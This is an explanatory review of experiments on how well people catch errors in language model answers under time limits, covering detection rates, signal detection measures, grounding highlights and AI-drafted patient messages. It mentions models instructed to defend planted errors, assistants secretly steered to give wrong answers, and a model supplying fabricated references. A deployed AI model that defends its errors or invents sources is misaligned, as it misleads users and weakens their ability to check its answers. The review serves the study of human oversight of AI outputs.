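# Checking language model answers under time pressure: how highlights, citations and explanations affect whether people catch errors

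## What checking an AI answer involves and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a question or an instruction. Some of what it writes is false, and the false parts tend to read as smoothly as the true ones. Verification means deciding whether an answer is correct by reading the answer, its evidence or outside sources. People who verify answers at work seldom have time to check everything, so designers add cues, which are highlights, citations, confidence scores and any other interface features that guide checking. Researchers need a few measures to find out whether a cue helps, and these measures are easy to confuse.

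For example, a clerk in a housing office has two minutes before a tenant calls back. The tenant moved in on 3 March and wants to leave early. The clerk has given the lease to a language model, which answered that clause 14 allows notice after six months, that the notice period is sixty days, and that the earliest leaving date is therefore 2 November. The clerk has to accept or reject this answer.

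### Three kinds of checking

A reader checking an AI answer about a lease can open the lease at clause 14 and look for the six months and sixty days given in the answer. This is checking against a supplied source, and it is quick if the answer names the clause. She cannot tell from the lease whether local tenancy law overrides it. For that she has to check against the outside world, which means searching and judging which page to believe. She can also follow the reasoning by counting six months from 3 March to 3 September, then sixty days to 2 November. The arithmetic is correct, but the model could still have misread a lease that requires ninety days. In two minutes she will probably finish one of these checks and start another.

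Experimenters often decide in advance how participants can check an answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people three tasks with planted errors and a limit of 15 minutes per task. In one, participants ranked survival equipment for the moon or the desert, with little to go on except common sense and the model's justifications. In another, they summarised a 700-word article and could find the 11 altered facts by checking against the article. In the third, they planned a trip to Copenhagen and could find the model's 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices, by searching the web. The experimenters also instructed the model to defend its errors, so participants could not check an answer by asking the model "are you sure?"

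### How researchers check answers in their own work

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use language models on tasks they had already planned, such as finding literature or summarising a paper. Each researcher worked on their task for 30 minutes of a one-hour video session while thinking aloud, and learned only afterwards that the study was about verification.

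Checking usually began when something seemed off. One researcher noticed that a summary did not use the authors' language. Another saw that the model had merged two items of a list. Long responses with at most five references in the text came with much longer source lists, in one case 33 entries, which led two people to go through the whole list. Most of these triggers depend on already knowing the material. People summarising a familiar paper checked the summary selectively, while those summarising a new one often accepted it unchecked, although they were the least likely to spot an error unaided.

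Participants did not always reject the errors they noticed. Six of the 16 participants reported inaccuracies but accepted them anyway. One saw that the model had written GPT-4 where the paper meant GPT-4v, and decided that it made no difference. Six participants put off checking until they needed the material for a paper, a thesis or a dataset. Another checked one quotation, found its two halves in the source, and then accepted the next two without checking them.

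The checks sometimes failed. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, then found the passage after dropping the word "theory". Others gave up on searching because the model had paraphrased. One participant asked three times for sources and received fabricated references in good academic format. Another discarded a paper because a tool had wrongly labelled it a "systematic review". A finance student made the most thorough check of reasoning, asking for a worked example of a formula and recomputing the values in a programming environment.

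Visani Scozzi and colleagues note that thinking aloud misses most quick decisions not to check. The researchers also did not establish beforehand which answers were wrong, so the study shows how people check but not what share of errors they catch.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to label what users wrote after receiving an answer in 489,283 real exchanges. When users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of their replies asked for support or disputed the answer. Only 1.33% of those answers contained a web address, so users who wanted a source usually had to find one themselves. In a survey of 192 people reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), 38% said they always check, 51% said they check selectively and 11% said they never do. The two results are closer than they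 look, because the survey percentages are of people while the chat log percentages are of replies, and the logs miss checks made outside the chat, such as web searches. Neither study shows whether the checking worked.

### The four outcomes

To measure that, somebody has to know which answers are wrong. Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers of which 950 are correct. The share correct, written p, is then 0.95. A careful checker goes through them all with these invented results:

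| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct (950) | 912 correct acceptances | 38 false rejections |
| Answer is wrong (50) | 20 cases of overreliance | 30 detections |

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker marks as wrong, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the checker marks as wrong, here 38 out of 950, or 4%. Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, here 40%, and it always adds up to 100% with the detection rate. The acceptance rate is the share of all answers that the checker accepts, here 93.2%. A rise in the acceptance rate is not necessarily an improvement, because the checker may be accepting more correct answers or more wrong ones.

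Overall accuracy is the share of all answers that the checker judges correctly:

A = p × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − p) × (detection rate)

For the careful checker, A = 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.942. Someone who accepts every answer without reading it catches no errors but scores higher, with A = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.

By this formula, checking improves accuracy only when detections outnumber false rejections. At p = 0.95, this requires a detection rate more than 19 times the false rejection rate, and the careful checker's is only 15 times as high. At p = 0.70, the same person with the same rates would score 85%, against 70% for accepting everything. Laboratory studies often use a p closer to 0.70, so a gain in accuracy they find may disappear with a model that is right more often. Accuracy also counts a needless second look and a missed error as equally bad, although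 they are not equally bad in the clerk's office. When errors are rare, ordinary work yields few of them to count, which is one reason for planting seeded errors, known mistakes mixed in among the answers.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A checker who rejects every answer catches every error, so the detection rate needs to be read together with the false rejection rate. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that human oversight depends on reliably detecting errors and propose analysing it with signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people decide on uncertain evidence.

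In this account every answer gives the checker some impression of wrongness, faint or strong. Wrong answers give a stronger impression on average, but the groups overlap, because some true answers look odd and some false ones look fine. The checker sets a cutoff and rejects whatever lies beyond it. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the standard formulas, which for checking answers become:

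d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the checker cannot tell wrong answers from right ones. A positive c means the checker is reluctant to call an answer wrong, and a negative c means the checker is ready to do so.

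Suppose that without any cue a checker catches 69% of wrong answers and rejects 31% of correct ones. Since z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5, d′ = 1 and c = 0. The designers then print the names of respectable institutions under every answer, and the checker becomes more lenient, catching 50% of wrong answers and rejecting 16% of correct ones. Since z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.16) is about −1, d′ is still 1, but c has risen to 0.5. If 95% of the answers are correct (p = 0.95), overall accuracy rises from 69% to 82%. The designers could report a large improvement even though the checker is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones and misses more errors.

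The institution names appear under right and wrong answers alike, so they either make every answer look a little sounder or make the checker demand more evidence before objecting. Neither effect changes d′, which measures how well the checker can tell right answers from wrong ones. A cue raises d′ only if it makes wrong answers look more different from right ones. A link to a passage that contradicts the answer could do so if the checker opens and reads it.

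Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, observed a shift of this kind in an experiment with 290 people. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no help, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation. All three designs that included a recommendation lowered the criterion (c) compared with no help, by 0.19 to 0.34, and the design that added an explanation lowered it most. Neither sensitivity (d′) nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. Participants with more task knowledge had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to the criterion. The study is good evidence that an interface can move the criterion alone, but only indirect evidence about how many AI errors people miss, because participants were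 looking for themes in the words rather than errors by the AI.

Studies of AI advice also differ in what they count as the signal, so their values of c can't be compared without checking how each study defines it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counts following correct advice as a hit. Across ten datasets, from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection, people whose first judgment conflicted with the AI's adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was correct and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. In this report's terms, that is a detection rate of 80% and a false rejection rate of 66%. Under either coding, d′ is roughly 0.4, which is poor, but c is about +0.6 in the paper's coding and −0.6 in this report's. These people were too ready to reject advice. Unlike the clerk, they had committed to a judgment before seeing the advice.

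z has no value at 0% or 100%. Wixted describes a common repair, which replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/N and a rate of 1 with 1 − 0.5/N, where N is the number of items. This repair can distort d′ when errors are rare. For the person who accepted all 1,000 answers, the repaired rates are 0.5/50 and 0.5/950, which give a d′ of about 0.95 even though that person read nothing. Testing similar numbers of right and wrong answers avoids this problem.

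### Trust, confidence and detection

Many studies use questionnaires about trust, which are easier to run than these other measures. Liu and colleagues describe trust as an attitude and reliance as an action that others can observe. Detection differs from both because it depends on whether the answer was wrong. Nine of the 16 academics in the think-aloud study used language models despite saying outright that they did not trust them.

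*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can recognize that an AI advisor is often wrong and still adopt its answers. Students discussed science and logic questions with an AI advisor. For one group, the advisor argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after each. They rated the frequency of its errors at 5.6 on a seven-point scale. On the fifth question, which the experimenters chose because the student was unsure of it, 61% still ended up with the advisor's answer, against roughly 40% expected by chance. The advisor was right on that question for about half of the students, so only part of this reliance was overreliance. Without feedback, people followed a consistently wrong advisor 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the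 time.

Confidence is also a poor substitute for the detection rate. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. In the fact-checking experiment of *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), participants who had AI explanations or retrieved evidence reported average confidence above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, in their wrong judgments. An interface that raises trust or confidence scores may raise, lower or not change the detection rate.

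### What "time" means in these studies

Time pressure is a limit on checking time, whether it comes from a countdown, a deadline or a workload. An experiment on grounding highlights set a two-minute limit. Liu and colleagues limited the whole task to 15 minutes and adjusted its difficulty so that participants would need the model's help to finish. This also created time pressure, but participants could divide the time as they liked. A limit can also be too long to create pressure. Jones and colleagues allowed five minutes per conversation, but conversations in their first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average. The think-aloud study limited each session to half an hour but set no deadline for individual answers.

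Other studies impose no time limit and measure seconds per decision as an outcome. This time is a weak indicator of how well people check. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, the correlation between time and accuracy was only 0.099 overall. Among participants who saw an explanation it was −0.539, so longer times went with worse judgments in that group. Time still matters when there are many answers to check. Benk and Miller recorded 28.9 seconds per decision when participants saw a plain recommendation and 48.5 seconds when they explored the evidence without one. In half an hour, a checker would get through 62 answers at the first pace and 37 at the second.

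## What a time limit does to checking

A housing clerk with two minutes to check a model's answer doesn't have time to open the lease, look up the local tenancy law and recount the days. She has to open fewer sources, spend less time on each, or rely more on what is already on the screen, which is mostly the model's answer. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people in a hurry follow wrong advice more often. The evidence is much more consistent that they make more mistakes, with or without advice. In *The PERFORM Study*, which tested trainee doctors on obstetrics and gynaecology, they answered 73.2% of questions correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one.

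### How a search gets cut short

Few experiments record how much a checker inspected before deciding. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) did so in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, which used airport X-ray images rather than language model answers. Forty-five novices looked for guns and knives under a countdown of either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. They saw the whole image briefly, then only a small window that they moved with the mouse, which let the software log how much of each bag they inspected.

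Someone searching a bag can stop as soon as they find a knife, but they have to go through the whole bag to be sure there isn't one. Checking an AI answer is similar, because one false date is enough to reject it, while only a complete check justifies accepting it. A time limit should therefore mostly shorten searches that find nothing wrong, and the results fit this prediction. Participants with 5 seconds moved the window faster than those with 10 seconds, uncovering 14.7% of the picture per second instead of 11.3%. They inspected about as much of the bag as the 10-second group when it held a weapon, but when it held none, they stopped earlier and declared it safe on less evidence.

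Participants looking for weapons in pictures were 90.4% accurate with 10 seconds and 83.7% accurate with 5. With the shorter limit, misses rose by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4.0. Sensitivity fell from 2.81 to 1.96, and the criterion rose from −0.24 to −0.05, so hurried participants were both worse at spotting weapons and less ready to report one. Most weapons were in the same quarter of the picture. With 10 seconds, participants found weapons elsewhere just as often, but with 5 seconds they found them 4.8 percentage points less often. Similarly, a hurried checker who has learned that a model tends to get citations wrong might check the citations and miss a wrong figure.

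The scoring rule contributed to the misses. An unanswered bag counted as "no threat", so running out of time could produce a miss but never a false alarm. One participant in the 5-second group never pressed the "no threat" key in time and let the countdown finish. An office has a similar rule if it sends out a draft whenever nobody objects by the deadline.

For half of the bags, participants had an automated aid that marked each bag as safe or dangerous and was right 85% of the time. Rieger and colleagues found no sign that the shorter limit made participants depend on the aid more. Participants had little reason to depend on it, since they were slightly more accurate without it (88.3%) than with it (86.3%).

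### A thirty-second countdown on reasoning puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, set a countdown for people who could consult a language model. In their Study 2, 485 people attempted seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind easily. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. Ten cents comes to mind first, but the correct answer is five cents.

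Participants could consult an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o for six of the seven puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, always with a short explanation. Participants typed in their own final answers. The study randomly assigned 228 of them to a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle and the other 257 to no limit.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
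|---|---|---|
| Correct on the puzzle without the assistant | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct on puzzles with the assistant available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Consulted the assistant when available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed correct advice after consulting | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice after consulting | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The limit lowered people's accuracy by 13 or 14 points, whether or not they could consult the assistant. It hardly changed how often they followed wrong advice, but it made them follow correct advice less often. If not following advice counts as rejecting it, the detection rate rose from 25.4% to 27.7% and the false rejection rate from 19.7% to 32.6%. These rates give a sensitivity of about 0.2 without the limit and −0.1 with it. Both values are close to zero, so participants could barely tell right advice from wrong even without the limit.

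Shaw and Nave tested whether the time limit changed people's preference for correct advice over wrong advice. They estimated that it reduced this preference, measured in odds, by 39%, but this reduction was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a 66% reduction to a 10% increase, p = 0.102).

These percentages also depend on how the researchers treated timeouts. Shaw and Nave scored every timeout as an incorrect answer, so the 32.6% reflects unfinished answers as well as poor reasoning. Participants who consulted the chatbot had to type a question, wait, read the reply and enter an answer, so they could run out of time even if they intended to follow its advice. If those trials also counted as not following the advice, the time limit lowered both follow rates without making anyone more sceptical.

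The study's main text doesn't include the number of timeouts, and even a small number would matter. If 3% of the trials with wrong advice timed out and were counted as not following it, people followed the wrong advice in 74.5% of the trials they answered, the same rate as without a limit. If 10% timed out, the rate would be 80%, and the limit would seem to have raised overreliance by almost six percentage points.

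Shaw and Nave pooled all three of their studies and examined the trials in which people consulted the assistant and it gave a wrong answer. Under time pressure, the share of these trials in which people rejected the answer and solved the puzzle fell from about 18% to 6.2%, while the share in which they rejected it but still failed rose from about 6% to 13.8%. By subtraction, the share in which they adopted it rose from about 76% to 80%. Shaw and Nave report that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of adopting the wrong answer rather than correcting it (odds ratio 3.19, confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88, p = 0.044). Most of the increase in the odds comes from the fall in successful corrections.

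The pooled figure of 80% is also higher than the 72.3% in Study 2, although both describe people who consulted an assistant that was wrong under the countdown. The paper does not explain the difference, but leaving timeouts out of only one of the counts would produce one.

A news account therefore overstates the Study 2 results if it says the timer made people defer to AI more often. There is better evidence that people who resisted a wrong answer were worse at replacing it with a right one when they were timed. This matters in the housing office too, because a clerk who correctly rejects 2 November still has to give the tenant a date.

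Shaw and Nave also describe the assistant as a buffer against time pressure. Among people who consulted it at least twice, accuracy under the countdown was 71.3% when the assistant was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, compared with 32.6% without it. A correct assistant clearly helped people in a hurry. But the countdown still lowered this group's accuracy by about eight or nine percentage points, whether the assistant was right or wrong. These people also chose how often to consult it, so they may have differed from other participants in other ways.

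### The same puzzles without a time limit

The countdown may have added so little overreliance partly because there was already so much without it. Shaw and Nave's Study 1 had no time limit. Its 359 participants came to a university laboratory, and the third who had no assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The others solved 71.0% when the assistant was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. After consulting it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident in their answers than the group without an assistant (77.0 versus 65.3 on a 100-point scale), although about half of the assistant's advice was wrong.

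Study 3, also without a time limit, shows that this behaviour can change. About half of its 450 online participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, against 20.0% in the comparison group, but still adopted more than half. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, 92.2% of the time against 87.6%. Sensitivity, calculated from these rates, was about 1.2 with pay and feedback and 0.3 without. Some of the gain probably came from working harder on the puzzles themselves, since accuracy on the puzzle without the assistant was 64.2% against 42.4%. Participants received pay and feedback together, so the study cannot separate their effects.

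### Advice that is on the screen from the start

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) found more overreliance under time pressure. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens using a list of rules that linked symptoms to treatments. Each alien had one best medicine and another that was acceptable but covered fewer symptoms. The AI was a simulated adviser, not a language model. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%, and gave a one-line explanation with each recommendation.

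Some participants saw the recommendation together with the question. Others answered alone first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Two on-screen clocks created the time pressure. One counted down the session, and the other counted down a suggested 60 seconds for each alien. At zero, the second clock turned red and kept counting into negative numbers, but participants could still answer.

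In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with or without these clocks. When the advice came first, the clocks raised overreliance from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008). When people answered first, overreliance rose from 36% to 44%, an increase that Swaroop and colleagues call marginal. The average time per alien fell from 76 seconds to 41 when the advice came first, and from 79 to 55 when people answered first.

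Although overreliance rose by 18 points, people's average score with advice first fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, compared with a fall from 0.66 to 0.51 without any AI. The fall with advice was small partly because the AI's advice was not the best for only 40% of aliens, so the extra overreliance affected about 7% of all answers. Also, accepting a medicine that was acceptable but not the best counted as overreliance even though it earned half a point. A hurried participant could confirm that the recommended medicine fitted the rules and stop without looking for a better one. The housing clerk would make the same mistake by confirming that clause 14 allows the tenant to leave on 2 November and never reaching a clause that allows an earlier date.

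The first experiment, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. When the advice came first, overreliance was 56% with the clocks and 51% without them, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.13). The comparison was weak because people who had worked against the clocks kept up the faster pace after the clocks were removed. Swaroop and colleagues therefore used separate groups in the second experiment.

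People who overrelied on advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. Another group saw advice before answering on some aliens and after answering on others. Under time pressure, the people in this group who relied more heavily on advice scored 55% on hard questions when they saw it first and 70% when they had to answer first. This result was exploratory, and people took longer when they had to answer first.

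Time pressure can reduce reliance on the AI when people have already chosen an answer. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to reconsider their own answer after seeing the AI's. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, cites a consistent finding that people with more time to decide were more likely to give up their first answer for the AI's. Keeping an existing answer is the quickest option in these cases, whereas copying the AI is quickest when its advice is there from the start.

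Extra time does not necessarily make people better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision were more likely to reject advice, whether it was correct or wrong. This is a correlation, and harder cases may have taken longer, but the pattern looks more like a greater willingness to reject advice than a better ability to spot errors.

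### More influence without more accepted errors

A count of accepted errors may not show a change in how much the advice influences people. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the decision of a simulated face recogniser (again not a language model) and then gave a final answer. There was no time limit on answering. Participants knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

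The aid helped most after the 2-second view. People changed their answer on 17.7% of those trials, compared with 14.8% after the 10-second view. Their first answers were worse after the shorter view, so the mostly correct system's answers differed from theirs more often and they had more chances to switch. This increases reliance even if people don't trust the system more.

On the pairs that the system got wrong, accuracy fell by 44.4% of its starting value when people saw the system's decision after a 2-second view, and by 31.1% after a 10-second view. The difference between time conditions was not significant. It was in the direction one would expect if time pressure increased overreliance, but each participant saw only two system errors per time condition, which is too few to settle the question. Hua and colleagues kept errors rare so that the simulated system would resemble a real one,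 but this made the study a weak test of overreliance.

Their results do show that participants relied on their own doubt when deciding whether to switch to the system's answer. Those who had only guessed switched on 30% of trials when the system was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who had been certain switched on 6.7% of trials in both cases. Their doubt did not indicate whether the system was wrong, and with the photographs gone, they had nothing left to check. A person verifying an AI answer is in a similar position if they can still see the answer but no longer have the source open.

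In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from an image-recognition model. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong assessment after seeing a wrong prediction. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger and increased the weight that the experts gave to the model's estimate.

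These two results are compatible because of the way the study defined a wrong assessment. Researchers often describe advice-taking as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI estimate

The weight on the advice, w, runs from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a certain genetic test. Suppose the true figure is 35%, the expert's own estimate is also 35% and the model says 15%. The final estimate is 29% with w = 0.30 and 26% with w = 0.45. The second is further from the true figure, but both count as correct. The results would show an accepted error only if the estimate fell below 25%, as it does with w = 0.60, which gives 23%. The experiment also produced few such cases, about 39 (7% of 560 assisted estimates), spread over the images with and without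 a time limit.

### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Time limit | What following the advice required | Accepted wrong advice under more pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 2 | 30 seconds, then no answer | Opening a chat, asking and copying | 72.3%, against 74.6% without a limit |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | 60 seconds suggested, late answers allowed | Choosing the option shown | 59%, against 41% |
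| Swaroop and colleagues, advice second | The same, plus 20 seconds suggested for revising | Changing one's own answer | 44%, against 36% |
| Hua and colleagues | 2, 5 or 10 seconds to view, unlimited time to answer | Changing one's own answer | No significant increase, few errors |
| Rieger and colleagues | 5 or 10 seconds, then "no threat" | Pressing the matching key | No sign of more dependence on the aid |
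| Rosbach and colleagues | Limit on half of the images | Moving an estimate | No more often, but with larger errors |

The effort of following the advice probably explains much of the difference between Shaw and Nave's results and those of Swaroop and colleagues. With 30 seconds left, opening a chat takes time that a participant could spend on the puzzle, and the share who consulted the assistant fell slightly. In the alien task the recommendation was already on the screen, and using it saved reading through a long list of rules. The starting level also matters, because overreliance has much more room to rise from 41% than from 74.6%. The alien task also counted accepting second-best advice as overreliance, and a person short of time could easily confirm such advice, while every wrong answer in the puzzles was simply false. The luggage aid is a different case because people did better without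 it.

This explanation fits the results but has not been tested directly, because none of these experiments changed only the effort needed to reach the advice. It does suggest that the results from the alien task that showed advice first apply better to ordinary verification than those from the puzzles with an optional chat, even though only the puzzles used a language model. A clerk checking an AI answer sees it before she has formed a view, and she can usually accept it with one click.

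*Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of reliance on AI tools, refers to "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance on external tools. It tests its measure on that basis, comparing programmers who have one hour for a task with others who have four. The evidence it lists includes the studies by Swaroop and colleagues and by Hua and colleagues, which both support some kind of increase in reliance. But only Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment found a significant rise in following bad advice, and that was when the advice came first. People short of time will rely more on a tool that is usually right, but they won't necessarily accept a larger share of its errors.

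### Doctors checking drafted messages

Primary-care doctors in the United States receive many written questions from patients, and many health systems now use language models to draft the replies. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 practising doctors reviewed and edited 18 such drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed the errors in 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four.

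Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists four errors in the AI drafts: a misspelled medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 doctors noticed the last error. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, while between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. At least a fifth must therefore have changed something in each faulty draft and left the error in place. A hospital that counted edits as a sign of careful review would have been misled. Ninety per cent of the doctors said that they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

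Neither account of the simulation mentions a time limit, so the low detection rate suggests how much professionals can miss without a deadline and is not evidence about time pressure. The blood clot and the ketoacidosis were also hard to catch from the draft alone, because a reply can be accurate about stomach bugs even when the patient has something else. The doctor had to go back to the patient's message and notice what the reply had left out. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, also says that omissions may be particularly hard to find because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Errors of this kind are likely to be the first that a hurried checker misses if they read only the draft.

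Thorough review can greatly reduce errors, but it takes time. *For the record* cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, 20 notes would take an hour and a half. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. The researchers concluded that editing the AI's replies may take longer than writing replies from scratch.

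Unneeded drafts can also add to the workload. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined about ten months of activity logs from 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The system wrote a draft for every incoming message, including the 80% that received no reply, so staff had more text to look through in the same working day.

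## Highlights that link an answer to the facts it uses

A checker in a hurry may read only the answer and not the text it is based on. Grounding highlights make the relevant facts in that text quicker to find by giving each fact the same colour as the phrase in the answer that came from it. In an experiment with a two-minute limit, people who had these highlights checked faster and accepted slightly more correct answers, but they also accepted many more wrong ones.

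### How Highlighted Chain of Thought works

A chain of thought is an answer in which the model writes out its steps before giving the result. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, added highlights to it in three stages:

1. The model copies out the question and puts numbered tags around the key facts.
2. It writes its answer step by step and puts the matching tag around each phrase that uses one of those facts.
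3. A short program removes the tags and shows each number as a colour, so that a fact has the same colour in the question and in the answer.

For the housing clerk's question, the model's output might look like this before the program adds the colours:

```
Question: The tenant moved in on <fact1>3 March</fact1>. The lease
allows notice after <fact2>six months</fact2>, and the notice period
is <fact3>sixty days</fact3>. What is the earliest leaving date?
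```

Answer: <fact2>Six months</fact2> after <fact1>3 March</fact1> is
3 September. Adding <fact3>sixty days</fact3> gives 2 November.
```

The model learns the format from eight worked examples in its instructions. In these, a phrase counts as a key fact if nobody could answer the question without it, and every tag in the answer has to match one in the question. The model then selects which phrases to tag in a new question, and the program that adds the colours doesn't check whether those are the right phrases or whether any are missing.

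Tagging also made the models themselves more accurate. Across five models, the average gain was between 2 and 3 percentage points on arithmetic, logic, reading and long, difficult questions.

### The two-minute experiment

Nguyen and colleagues collected 120 tagged responses to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them correct, and made a copy of each without the tags. They then asked 63 students to judge ten responses each as correct or incorrect. Each student saw either only highlighted responses or only plain ones, had up to two minutes per response, and was told not to use scratch paper or outside sources. Both groups judged the same texts, so better answers from the model can't explain the difference between the groups.

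| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per response | 62.38 seconds | 47.26 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 78.82% | 84.48% |
| Wrong answers rejected (detection rate) | 72.21% | 54.83% |
| False rejection rate | 21.18% | 15.52% |
| Overall accuracy, half of answers wrong | 75.5% | 69.7% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.11 | 0.45 |

The last four rows, calculated from the group averages, suggest that highlights made students more willing to accept an answer (the criterion) and slightly worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones (sensitivity). The change in criterion alone would have lowered the detection rate to about 60%, which is most of the drop to 55%. The lower sensitivity accounts for the rest.

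Students varied widely around these averages. On wrong answers, the spread was 30 points with highlights and 22 without. If these figures are standard deviations across students and the groups were about equal in size, the 17-point fall in detection has a margin of error of about 13 points, and the rise of almost 6 points on correct answers has a margin of about 12. The evidence that highlights reduced detection is therefore fairly strong, but the improvement on correct answers could be due to chance.

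Nguyen and colleagues' treatment of timeouts makes that benefit even more doubtful. They recorded a timeout as a verdict of "incorrect", reasoning that someone who can't verify an answer in time has little confidence in it. A timeout therefore counted as a detection if the answer was wrong and as a false rejection if it was right. The group without highlights was slower, so it probably had more timeouts. If it timed out on 10% of responses and the highlight group never did, then on the responses it judged in time, its detection rate would be 69% and its false rejection rate 12%, both better than the highlight group's.

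### How often the model has to be right

Taken at face value, highlights gained 5.66 points on correct answers and lost 17.38 on wrong ones. They raise overall accuracy if

p × 5.66 > (1 − p) × 17.38

which requires p, the share correct, to exceed about 0.754. If a missed error costs k times as much as a false rejection, the right-hand side becomes k times as large. The threshold rises to about 0.94 for k = 5 and 0.98 for k = 20. In the housing office a false rejection costs the clerk another look at the lease, but a missed error could cost the tenant a month's rent.

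Nguyen and colleagues reply that models are usually right. They combined the students' scores with the accuracy of five models on 17 sets of test questions, and estimated that highlights would help people check answers more accurately, by 3.33 points on average. They estimated that highlights would lower accuracy on SpartQA, a set of questions about spatial relations that the models answered correctly only 47% to 72% of the time.

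Their arithmetic is correct, but it compares highlights only with plain text and leaves out the option of accepting everything unread. For 1,000 answers of which 900 are correct, the students' rates give:

| | Without highlights | With highlights | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 28 | 45 | 100 |
| Correct answers rejected | 191 | 140 | 0 |
| Overall accuracy | 78.2% | 81.5% | 90.0% |
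| Checking time | 17.3 hours | 13.1 hours | None |

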